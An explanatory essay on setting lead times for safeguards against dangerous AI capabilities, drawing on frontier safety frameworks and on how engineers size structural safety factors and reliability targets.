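# How far ahead of a dangerous AI capability its safeguards should be ready

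## What a safeguard lead time is and how it can fail

A safeguard lead time is the planned gap between the date a protection against a dangerous AI capability will be ready and the date forecasters expect a model to reach that capability. AI developers and governments plan ahead because some protections take a long time to build. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address before a model's release.

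Planning starts from a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. For example, a model reaches Critical, the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Safeguards for this threshold might include filters on harmful requests, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

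### Arrival and readiness

The arrival date is the date on which a model first crosses the threshold, usually on the developer's own computers before any customer has access. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that safety planning should be based on this event rather than the commercial launch, because a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. If safeguards are late, the developer can still hold a High model back from release, but delaying release is not enough for a Critical one.

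Planners also have to decide whose models to forecast. A developer's filters protect only its own products, so it can forecast when its own models will first have the dangerous capability. A government preparing power companies for AI-driven attacks has to forecast when anyone's model will first have it, which will be no later than the date for any single developer.

The readiness date is the date on which the matching safeguard works, has passed its tests and is fully rolled out.

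In August 2026, OpenAI may have reached a dangerous capability before its safeguards were ready. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It was still putting stricter security controls in place and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads remained on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. The company had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, partly because of a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

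It is unclear when Astra crossed the threshold, or whether it had by August 7. Tests can narrow down when a model reached a capability but seldom give an exact date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it has crossed, which means acting on an earlier date. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, since better tools and techniques may later draw more out of the same model. A model can therefore have crossed a threshold before its developer realizes it.

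### How the plan fails

The lead time is a subtraction:

lead time = forecast arrival date − planned readiness date

The plan fails when arrival comes first, so that a model crosses the threshold while the safeguard is unfinished. The probability of that outcome is the chance of being late. A positive lead time on paper does not rule it out, because both dates are estimates and their errors add up. If the capability arrives *a* months early and the safeguard is ready *b* months late, then

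actual gap = lead time − *a* − *b*

and the safeguard is late whenever *a* + *b* exceeds the lead time. Take a lead time of 12 months. A capability that arrives seven months early leaves five months. A build that then overruns by six months uses up those five and one more, although neither miss came anywhere near 12 on its own. Errors can also cancel: *a* is negative if the capability arrives later than forecast, and that buys back an overrun.

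Preparing a safeguard too early also uses staff and computing power that could have gone elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* judges this a much smaller problem than being late, so it recommends that safety policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

Safeguards need a lead time even under if-then rules, in which a predefined capability triggers a predefined response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes such rules, which don't require anyone to predict when the capability will arrive. Its case against prediction is that experts disagree by orders of magnitude about AI timelines and that capabilities can emerge abruptly. That is a good reason to have such rules, but the response can use only safeguards that already exist when the capability appears. If the right safeguard takes a year to build and work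 has not begun, the developer must either halt for a year or continue without protection. Avoiding that choice requires starting work a year earlier, based on a forecast.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's thinking. Developers can use forecasts of when a dangerous capability will arrive to decide when its safeguards should be ready, but they have to begin work before there is clear evidence of the capability, a difficulty the paper calls the "evidence dilemma". The approach assumes that progress is roughly continuous, with no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually. It does not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, because AI systems that speed up AI research could compress years of progress into a shorter period. Much of the disagreement over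 forecasting is about whether capabilities will jump despite gradual growth in inputs. If they do, the track record of past forecasts is a poor guide to the accuracy of the next one, and a safety margin computed from that record doesn't deserve much trust.

### Who sets lead times now

AI developers mostly write their own frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies that had published one. Nine of the policies define capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are in place. Governments have begun to influence what the policies contain. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union has a voluntary code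 that developers can use to show that they comply with its AI Act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring the information needed to set a lead time. Companies that sign it estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and companies must state its assumptions and uncertainties. They also describe the safeguards each tier would need. Separately, they apply a safety margin when judging whether a model's risk is acceptable, and that margin must reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The code gives no formula for using any of this to set a date by which safeguards must be ready. The EU's AI Office also had little forecasting capacity at the outset. In a statement reproduced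 with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's drafting chairs warned that nobody at the office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and urged it to set up a foresight unit.

Company policies rarely derive a lead time from the spread of past errors either. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and allows the company to adjust them if progress speeds up. Google may decide on the specific safeguards only once a model reaches that level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs thresholds with planned safeguards and puts the work into a public roadmap whose goals are "not hard commitments". It also does not specify in detail, this far ahead, which safeguards will be needed. This caution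 is understandable, but a company cannot estimate how long a safeguard will take to build without some idea of what it is, and without that estimate it cannot calculate a lead time.

### Correctable error and residual error

A phrase like "historical accuracy" covers two faults in a forecasting record that need different remedies. In an invented example, a team forecast when models would cross five thresholds, and models crossed them 5, 1, 8, 1 and 5 months sooner than predicted. The forecasts were all too late, by an average of 4 months. This is a steady bias, and the team can correct it by moving its next forecast 4 months earlier.

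Subtracting 4 months from each miss leaves +1, −3, +4, −3 and +1. These average zero, so shifting the date further won't help. Their standard deviation, 3 months, is the residual error, or what remains after the team corrects the biases it knows about.

After a team corrects its forecast for a known bias, only the residual error should set the margin, because a margin protects against not knowing which way, or how far, the next forecast will miss. Suppose for simplicity that the safeguard's own readiness date is certain, that the residual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 months, and that the team accepts a 5% chance of being late. The team then needs a margin of about 4.9 months before the corrected date. If it forgets the correction and counts 4.9 months back from its original date, 4 of those months only offset the bias. Less than one month of real margin remains,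 and the safeguard is late about 38% of the time.

A team makes the opposite mistake if it moves the date to correct for its bias but still sizes the margin on the raw misses, which look like a spread of 4.8 months around zero. This counts the bias twice, so the team aims to finish three months earlier than it needs to.

With only five forecasts, the 4-month average is uncertain by more than a month, and a bias that held for earlier thresholds may not hold for the next one. The residual error should include both uncertainties about the correction.

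### The running example

The calculations from here on use one set of illustrative figures, which don't come from a real forecast or project. A developer expects a model to cross a threshold in 24 months and the matching safeguard to take 12 months to build. Each estimate has a relative error of 25%, which gives a standard deviation of 6 months for the crossing and 3 months for the build. The developer accepts a 5% chance that the safeguard will be late. We start by assuming that neither central estimate has a known bias.

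The 24 months is a median, which means the capability is equally likely to arrive before or after it. Similarly, there is a 5% chance that the capability arrives before the 5th percentile and a 5% chance that it arrives after the 95th. The standard deviation measures spread, and is roughly the typical distance of an outcome from the average. Its exact value is the square root of the average squared distance.

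Converting a standard deviation into percentiles requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle. The 5th percentile for arrival is then 24 − 1.645 × 6, or about 14.1 months.

A lognormal distribution suits quantities that cannot fall below zero and whose errors are proportional to their size, as is often true of durations. The logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and the log standard deviation measures its spread. With a log standard deviation of 0.25, moving up one standard deviation multiplies the median by about 1.28, and moving down one divides it by the same number. For arrival, this gives 30.8 and 18.7 months, an error of roughly 25% either way. The distribution extends further on the late side than on the early side.

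| Months from a start today | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, normal | 14.1 | 24 | 33.9 |
| Arrival, lognormal | 15.9 | 24 | 36.2 |
| Readiness, normal | 7.1 | 12 | 16.9 |
| Readiness, lognormal | 8.0 | 12 | 18.1 |

If work starts today, the lead time is 24 − 12 = 12 months. Dividing 24 by 12 gives a lead-time factor of 2, the counterpart of an engineer's safety factor.

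A 12-month lead time covers a bad result on either date alone. On the normal curves, a 12-month build is still finished before a capability that arrives at month 14.1, and a build that runs to month 16.9 is still finished before an arrival at month 24. If the capability arrives that early and the build runs that late, the safeguard is almost three months late. If the errors are unrelated, both dates turn out at least that badly only once in 400 cases. But many milder combinations also fail, such as an arrival at month 15 and a build of 16 months, so whether 12 months is enough depends on whether the total probability of all the failing combinations is under 5%.

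## How engineers size safety factors

Structural engineers face a similar problem. A beam breaks if the load on it exceeds its strength, and its designer knows neither exactly. Designers usually protect against this by multiplying the expected load by a number, called a factor of safety, before deciding how strong to make the beam. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, finds the earliest recorded use of the term in an 1858 engineering manual by W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

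### Limit load, ultimate load and margin

The calculation starts from the limit load. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, define it as the maximum load that designers expect on a structure in its lifetime, anywhere in the fleet. Multiplying it by the factor of safety gives the ultimate load, which the structure must carry without breaking:

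ultimate load = factor of safety × limit load

margin of safety = (load the part can carry ÷ ultimate load) − 1

Suppose the largest load expected on a bracket, its limit load, is 100 kilonewtons, and the safety factor is 1.5. The bracket must then withstand an ultimate load of 150 kilonewtons. If it can carry 165, its margin of safety is 165 ÷ 150 − 1, or 0.10. A margin of zero passes, because the bracket can still carry 1.5 times the limit load. If the margin is negative, the designer has to strengthen the bracket.

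Outside aerospace, "safety margin" often means something different. Hansson uses it for a reserve that engineers add instead of multiplying, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight. A lead time in months is an additive reserve of this kind, and the lead-time factor is the multiplicative version.

Metal parts can also fail by bending permanently, which happens above a load called the yield load. An older US rule for small aircraft, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008), covers both bending and breaking. It requires the structure to take its limit load without harmful permanent deformation and to hold its ultimate load for at least three seconds.

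### Where the standard values come from

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires manufacturers of large passenger aircraft to use a safety factor of 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. The same factor applies to large helicopters. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen explain in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that the number grew out of experience with aircraft that flew safely. In the early 1920s, US designers worked with a nominal factor of 2, often without clearly defining the load it multiplied. The Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then engineers could see that aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were holding up.

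Zipay and colleagues reject the popular explanation that the 1.5 safety factor is simply the ratio of aluminium's breaking strength to its yield strength. The Air Corps had already chosen 1.5 for tail loads when it began using the alloy in question, and this ratio ranged from 1.25 to 1.85 across aircraft materials of the period.

Spacecraft designers use a safety factor of 1.4 against breaking, a figure from a US Air Force study of the booster for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed spaceplane. It was chosen to save weight and paired with a factor of 1.1 against yielding (permanent deformation). Later NASA programs kept the 1.4 but accepted 1.0 against yielding. To compensate, engineers made extreme loads less likely, for example by updating the ascent software on launch day and restricting how the vehicle could fly on re-entry.

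Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 cuts an aircraft's structural weight by about 4%. They also model the loss of safety in a deliberately simple way, assuming that loads follow a bell curve centred on zero and that every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations from zero, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 standard deviations and a factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2. The chance of a load beyond the breaking point rises nearly fourfold, from about 1 in 290,000 to 1 in 75,000.

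The minimum factors in NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) are higher for materials and shapes that are harder to analyze:

| Structure | Minimum factor against breaking |
|---|---|
| Metal | 1.4 |
| Composite, uniform areas | 1.4, or 1.5 if engineers test the flight hardware itself |
| Composite, joints and changes of thickness, where failure would endanger people | 2.0 |
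| Glass on robotic missions, tested | 3.0 |
| Unpressurized glass on robotic missions, analysis only | 5.0 |

Engineers have trouble calculating how the load spreads at a joint in a composite part. Glass is brittle, always contains flaws, and cracks faster when moisture is present. NASA warns that published figures for its strength almost never apply to space hardware. The safety factor for glass rises from 3 to 5 if engineers skip the test.

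NASA's standard sets no safety factor for metal structures that have not been strength-tested. Projects that want to skip the test generally need a larger factor than tested structures do, and they must also have a reason to trust the analysis, such as a simple design with well-known loads, a close resemblance to a structure that has already passed its tests, or successful tests of the parts that are hardest to analyze.

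Engineers have often looked for a shortcut to sizing safety factors. Zipay and colleagues found that a factor of 2 for untested structures had spread through the Space Shuttle and Space Station programs until many designers treated it as a rule. But the launch shroud of the Skylab space station had used a factor of 3, and NASA's Goddard center had recommended 2.6. Zipay and colleagues object that no factor makes up for misunderstanding how the load travels through the structure. If the analysis has left a part out of the load path, doubling the load assumed for the other parts won't make the missing part strong enough.

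### Allowing for variable materials

Engineers also build caution into the strength figure before they apply a safety factor. Samples of the same alloy break at different loads, so designers use a value that nearly all samples exceed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material strength properties and material design values* sets two levels. If one part's failure could make the whole component fail, at least 99% of the material must be stronger than the design value, with 95% confidence. If other parts could take over the load, 90% is enough, again with 95% confidence. Engineers call these A-basis and B-basis values, after the labels in military handbooks. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003) explains that US manufacturers previously had to use those handbooks.

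The confidence requirement lowers the A-basis value when fewer specimens are tested. If strengths follow a bell curve and the designer knows their average and spread exactly, the value is 2.3 standard deviations below the average. With only 30 test specimens it is about 3.1 below, and with ten about 4.0. More testing can therefore justify a lighter part made of the same metal. Manufacturers can also test a specimen from every item and use a higher value for the items that pass.

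Building codes account for differences between materials with a resistance factor, a number no greater than 1 by which engineers multiply the calculated strength. A smaller factor means a larger reserve. Larsen and Raju report that resistance factors are typically smaller for wood and masonry than for concrete, and larger for steel than for concrete. For a steel bar in tension, the US manual uses 0.90 against yielding, which raises the required strength by 11%, and 0.75 against rupture, which raises it by 33%. Code writers also choose smaller factors for types of failure that researchers have studied less.

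Soil varies even more, since it isn't manufactured to a specification and a few boreholes sample only a little of it. Foundation engineers have traditionally wanted a calculated bearing capacity two to three times the load. Foundations can still be less reliable than other parts of a structure. STRUCTURE magazine's *Operational, Redundancy, and Ductility Factors for Bridge Structures* (2020) gives the example of a foundation slope in front of a bridge, which may be impractical to design to the reliability engineers generally assume for the bridge code.

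### Calculating a factor from the spread

If engineers know how much load and strength vary, they can calculate the safety factor needed for a given reliability. Suppose the strength *R* and the load *S* are independent and lognormally distributed, with log standard deviations V_R and V_S. The structure fails when *R* < *S*, or equivalently when ln *R* − ln *S* < 0.

Each logarithm follows a bell curve, so their difference does too. Its average is ln(median strength ÷ median load). Its standard deviation is √(V_R² + V_S²), because the variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the reliability index, written β, which counts how many standard deviations separate the average outcome from failure:

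β = ln(median strength ÷ median load) ÷ √(V_R² + V_S²)

Rearranging gives the factor:

median strength ÷ median load = exp(β√(V_R² + V_S²))

The probability of failure is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its average. For β = 3 that is 0.135%, or about 1 in 740. If load and strength both have a spread of 0.15, the combined spread is √(0.0225 + 0.0225) = 0.212, and the factor is exp(3 × 0.212) = 1.89. If the spread of either the load or the strength doubles to 0.30, the combined spread is 0.335 and the factor rises to 2.74.

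Because the formula squares the spreads, the larger one mostly determines the safety factor. With spreads of 0.15 and 0.30, the factor is 2.74. Cutting the smaller spread by two thirds, to 0.05, lowers the factor only to 2.49, while halving the larger spread lowers it to 1.89. An engineer with money for one research project should usually spend it on whichever quantity is less certain.

Larsen and Raju give the formula with means instead of medians, as is common in structural codes. The two versions agree when the spreads are equal and differ slightly otherwise. With spreads of 0.15 and 0.30, a ratio of medians of 2.74 corresponds to a ratio of means of 2.64.

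The 1.89 is the ratio of a typical strength to a typical load, whereas aircraft designers apply their 1.5 between a high load and a low strength, so the two factors are not comparable. Suppose that both spreads are 0.15, that the limit load is three standard deviations above the median load, and that the A-basis strength is 2.33 standard deviations below the median strength. A factor of 1.5 between those two values makes the median strength about 3.3 times the median load. The formula then gives β = 5.7, which means a failure probability below one in 100 million, although no one has enough test data to confirm a probability that small.

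### Partial factors and calibration to past practice

Engineers can predict some loads much better than others, but a single safety factor applies the same margin to all of them. The weight of a concrete floor, for example, varies much less than the weight of the people and furniture on it. Modern building codes therefore use partial factors, with a separate number for each kind of load and each kind of strength.

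Larsen and Raju quote US load factors of 1.2 for a building's own weight and 1.6 for the load on its floors. A steel bar that carries 100 kilonewtons of each has a factored load of 120 + 160 = 280 kilonewtons. Dividing by the resistance factor of 0.90 gives a required strength of 311 kilonewtons, which is 1.56 times the actual load of 200. If the building's weight contributes 40 of those 200 kilonewtons and the floor load contributes 160, the required strength rises to 338 kilonewtons, or 1.69 times the actual load, because more of the load is hard to predict.

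NASA engineers designed the Space Shuttle's lightweight external tank with a safety factor of 1.25 for highly predictable loads, such as steady thrust, and 1.4 for the rest. This helped them remove 6,000 pounds from the structure.

Partial factors can come from the same reliability index. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, gives a simple method for quantities that follow a bell curve. It starts by finding a design value for each one:

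design value = mean × (1 − αβV)

V is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The weight α reflects how much the quantity contributes to the total uncertainty, and is positive for strengths and negative for loads. With β = 3 and V = 0.15 for both strength and load, α is about 0.71 for strength and −0.71 for load. The design strength is then 0.68 of the mean strength, and the design load is 1.32 times the mean load. Codes usually list the strength that 95% of samples exceed, here 0.75 of the mean, so the partial factor for strength is 0.75 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.11. If the code lists the mean load, the partial factor for load is 1.32. An engineer can use both factors without calculating any probabilities.

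US code writers chose β largely by calibration, which means they worked out how reliable existing designs were and set new factors to give similar results. *Probability Based Load Criteria* (Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues, 1982) assessed existing practice and gathered the statistics. In a companion paper, Ellingwood, MacGregor and colleagues (1982) calculated load factors by constrained optimization, a search for the best-fitting values within set limits. The work on steel buildings took seven years, according to Larsen and Raju. It led to a β of 3 for members such as beams and 4.5 for the connectors that join them.

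Code writers calibrated the new codes to give about the same average reliability as the old ones, with less variation from one structure to another. Calibrating to old codes assumes that past practice was both safe and economical. If the old structures were stronger than they needed to be, or had not yet faced their worst loads, the new factors repeat the error. This method also requires many structures that have already stood for years.

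### Whether probabilities should replace factors

If a safety factor can be calculated from a failure probability, engineers could in principle set the probability directly and drop the factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the conventional factor or be treated as its only rational measure, because strength divided by load is a random quantity and a single value of the factor only indicates where that quantity's distribution is centred. Two structures with a factor of 2 can have very different probabilities of failure if the loads on one vary more.

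Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps. But in most applications, uncertainties prevent it from giving an objective probability of failure, and they regard safety factors as indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability.

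Hansson's earlier paper lists five things that safety factors conventionally guard against: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, errors in the theory of how a structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human mistakes. Engineers can often describe the first two with probability distributions, but even for these they seldom have enough data on extreme values. When test results fit more than one type of distribution, the probability of a rare failure can be almost undetermined.

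Disagreement about how a material's strength is distributed matters much more to a planner who wants a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure than to one who accepts a 5% chance. Suppose a material has a median strength of 100 and a spread of 15%. Under a normal distribution, 5% of samples are weaker than 75. Under a lognormal distribution, 5% are weaker than 78, a difference that a modest test program could easily miss. But the chance that a sample is weaker than 50 is about 1 in 2,300 under the normal distribution and 1 in 520,000 under the lognormal.

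The other three items on Hansson's list are errors in the theory or in its use. It is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder whose analysis shows that a new ship will almost certainly not sink, so lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

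Vrouwenvelder is more optimistic about probabilities. He treats them as degrees of belief instead of long-run frequencies, so an engineer can estimate how likely a model is to be wrong and revise that probability as evidence arrives. This approach can in principle cover every kind of uncertainty, but he accepts that in practice engineers still rely on separate quality checks to catch human error, and on robust designs in which local damage does not bring down the whole structure. He also considers deliberate attacks extremely difficult to model, because the attacker is trying to make the load exceed the strength.

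In practice, the two sides differ less than their arguments suggest. *Codes and standards for structural design* (Köhler, Sørensen and Ellingwood, 2025) reports that most design standards still contain simplified rules that are only partly probabilistic. NASA considers its fixed factors adequate based on past experience, but approves probabilistic alternatives case by case. Larsen and Raju want aerospace to adopt partial factors, partly because engineers can apply them without specializing in statistics.

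Writers also disagree about what the factor is for. Zipay and colleagues say it covers loads above the limit, the excessive bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover bad analysis, poor design, manufacturing mistakes or variation in materials, which designers must deal with separately. Hansson's list includes several of these. The two positions are compatible if Zipay and colleagues are describing what a designer may rely on and Hansson is describing what the extra strength sometimes does. For example, a part with a misdrilled hole may survive because of the factor, but nobody should approve the hole for that reason.

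Hansson is right that a failure probability leaves out some dangers, but this does not show that a particular safety factor is large enough to cover them. The best evidence for the factor of 1.5 used in aircraft is their good structural record over decades. A new factor would have no such record, even if it looked cautious.

### How far the analogy with lead times goes

A safeguard is on time if the capability takes longer to arrive than the safeguard takes to build. Arrival time corresponds to strength, since more of it is better, and build time corresponds to load. The lead-time factor is the central estimate of arrival time divided by the central estimate of build time, so it is comparable with the 1.89 and 2.74 above. Comparing it with aviation's 1.5 would make a plan look safer than it is. The same mathematics applies once a planner has estimated the spread of each time, but the factors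 in engineering standards do not apply, because they reflect the behavior of metal, glass and timber.

Each capability threshold is first crossed only once, so a forecaster may have just a handful of earlier thresholds to learn from, each for a different capability and under different conditions. Materials engineers, by contrast, can break dozens of samples of one alloy. AI planners can still use probabilities. Vrouwenvelder's degrees of belief apply to single events, and Larsen and Raju point out that spacecraft typically fly once, in conditions that engineers cannot measure well beforehand. But even the designer of a one-off spacecraft has test data on the metal. AI planners also cannot calibrate their safety factor as code writers did, because there is no large stock of past lead times that proved long enough.

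Planners also cannot test a capability's forecast arrival date the way engineers test a structure. NASA usually qualifies a launch vehicle structure by building a duplicate and loading it to the ultimate load. Forecasters can at best check their method against thresholds that models have already crossed, which resembles NASA's allowance for untested structures that are similar to tested ones. The check becomes less reliable as the future threshold differs more from past ones, and a new training method could widen that difference without anyone noticing. Build times are easier to test, because a developer can complete one difficult part of a safeguard early and compare the time it took with the plan.

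The biggest difference is that the arrival time of a dangerous capability depends partly on what the planner does, whereas the strength of a steel beam does not depend on how safe its designer feels. Hansson cites evidence that people change their behavior when they feel safer: drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. A developer whose safeguards are ahead of schedule might likewise train its next model sooner and use up the lead time it had gained.

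Developers can also delay the arrival of further capabilities, as OpenAI did for its own models when it held back its largest planned training run in August 2026. Similarly, NASA used flight restrictions to keep loads down after it accepted a lower safety factor. A developer that could be relied on to stop in time would need less lead time for its own models, but a government preparing for any company's models could not count on that reduction.

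The formula for β also assumes that strength and load are independent, but the capability's arrival time and the safeguard's build time may not be. AI that speeds up research could bring both the capability and the safeguard forward, and the two effects would partly cancel out. Moving engineers from safeguards to model training would bring the capability forward and delay the safeguard, making the chance that the safeguard is late higher than the formula gives.

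## Setting the acceptable chance that safeguards are late

A planner needs to set an acceptable chance of being late before calculating a lead time, just as an engineer needs a target reliability before calculating a safety factor. The 5% in the running example is an assumption. For a real safeguard, the most direct way to choose the figure is to compare the harm of being late with the drawbacks of being early.

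### Balancing late against early

Shops face this choice when they order stock for a single season. The solution is called the newsvendor rule, after newspaper sellers, who lose sales if they order too few copies and are left with waste paper if they order too many. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare applies it to Christmas ornaments that cost a shop $55 each and sell for $80 before Christmas or $40 afterwards. The shop misses out on $25 of profit for each ornament it is short and loses $15 on each one left over. It should keep adding to its order while the chance of selling the next ornament before Christmas is above 15 ÷ (15 + 25), or 37.5%. It has a 55% chance of selling a seventh and a 25% chance of selling an eighth, so it should order seven.

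For a safeguard, let c_late be the cost of each month in which a model is over the threshold without protection, and c_early the cost of each month in which a finished safeguard waits for the capability to arrive. Let *p* be the chance that the safeguard is on time. Suppose the planner moves the readiness date one day earlier. With probability *p* the safeguard would have been on time anyway, and the change adds a day of waiting. With probability 1 − *p* it would have been late, and the change removes a day without protection. Moving the date is worthwhile until the two effects balance:

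(1 − *p*) × c_late = *p* × c_early

*p* = c_late ÷ (c_late + c_early)

If a month without safeguards is 19 times as bad as a month of having them ready early, the best target is a 95% chance (19 ÷ 20) of having them ready on time. If it is 99 times as bad, the best target is 99%.

Applied in reverse, the rule implies that a developer accepting a 5% chance of being late is acting as if a month without safeguards cost 19 times as much as a month of waiting. If waiting costs $2 million a month, the implied harm from an unprotected month is $38 million, which seems low for a capability that could cause a catastrophe.

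The answer also depends on whose losses the planner counts. The developer pays for early readiness, while most of the harm from a late safeguard falls on other people. If the true ratio is 19 but the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, its own ratio is 1.9, and the chance of being on time that best serves its interests drops to 66%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable.

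### Targets in structural codes

Structural codes weigh costs in a similar way. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international expert group, publishes targets that depend on how bad a failure would be and how expensive it is to add safety. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives them as yearly values of the reliability index, with the matching failure probabilities in brackets:

| Relative cost of added safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
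|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1 million) |

The failure of a silo would have minor consequences, that of an apartment building moderate ones, and that of a hospital or main bridge large ones. Course slides from JCSS (2025) present this table as still current, but warn that it is hard to decide which class a structure belongs in.

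*Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2014) compares several other standards, which give different numbers. The Eurocode, the European standard, sets 50-year targets of 3.3 for farm buildings (a failure probability of about 1 in 2,100), 3.8 for homes and offices (about 1 in 14,000), and 4.3 for grandstands and public buildings (about 1 in 120,000). These targets don't vary with the cost of safety, but those in the 1998 version of the international standard ISO 2394 did. For failures with great consequences, its lifetime targets ran from 3.1 if safety was expensive to 4.3 if it was cheap. A 2014 draft added minimum yearly targets to protect human life, from 3.1 to 4.2 depending on the cost of saving lives.

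If each year's risk is independent, the JCSS target for an ordinary office building allows a 50-year failure probability about nine times as high as the Eurocode target does. Holický and colleagues caution that the years are not really independent, which narrows the gap, but they conclude that the targets vary too widely and need revision. The National Academies observe that writers of structural codes have typically set low target probabilities for high-consequence events by judgment and "somewhat arbitrarily".

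The running example's 5% looks lax beside these figures. The closest match in the JCSS tables is a yearly index of 1.7, the middle target for permanent damage that makes a structure less usable but does not threaten life. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a late safeguard only makes a disaster more likely for a period. JCSS gives no target for the most extreme consequences and instead recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that nobody should build the structure.

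Codes also tie each target to a period, and a lead-time target likewise needs a defined scope. A developer with five thresholds that accepts a 5% chance of being late on each has a 23% chance of being late at least once, if the errors are unrelated. To keep the overall chance at 5%, it can accept only about 1% on each. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million.

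### Limits proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues want AI developers to adopt risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given amount of harm. UK nuclear regulation, for example, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI developers would set such a limit, then work out which model capabilities would push risk above it without safeguards, and use those as their capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are unreliable and companies have an incentive to make them low.

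Most developers have not taken the first step, which is to define how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they usually use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. These thresholds capture whether harm is possible but often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance because the framework referred to "acceptable" risk without defining it. The Frontier Model Forum says risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm, but considers them hard to implement without historical data.

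Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, tentatively suggest risk thresholds based on a survey of other industries, where the maximum tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. They would put the threshold for Anthropic's ASL-4, then the highest of its planned safety levels, somewhere in that range, and the threshold for the level below it 100 times lower. Both thresholds apply to a model's risk before safeguards, which is the risk people face while a safeguard is late. The range spans six orders of magnitude, so it rules out careless plans but is too wide to set a target.

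Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from expected harm:

expected yearly harm = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

The estimate of added harm is the sum of the increases AI causes across different kinds of attack, scaled by how widely the model is available. The cyber estimates assume that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI. For a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to an estimated 1.5% of its level under public access. This implies that public access without safeguards would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year, or $5.6 billion a month.

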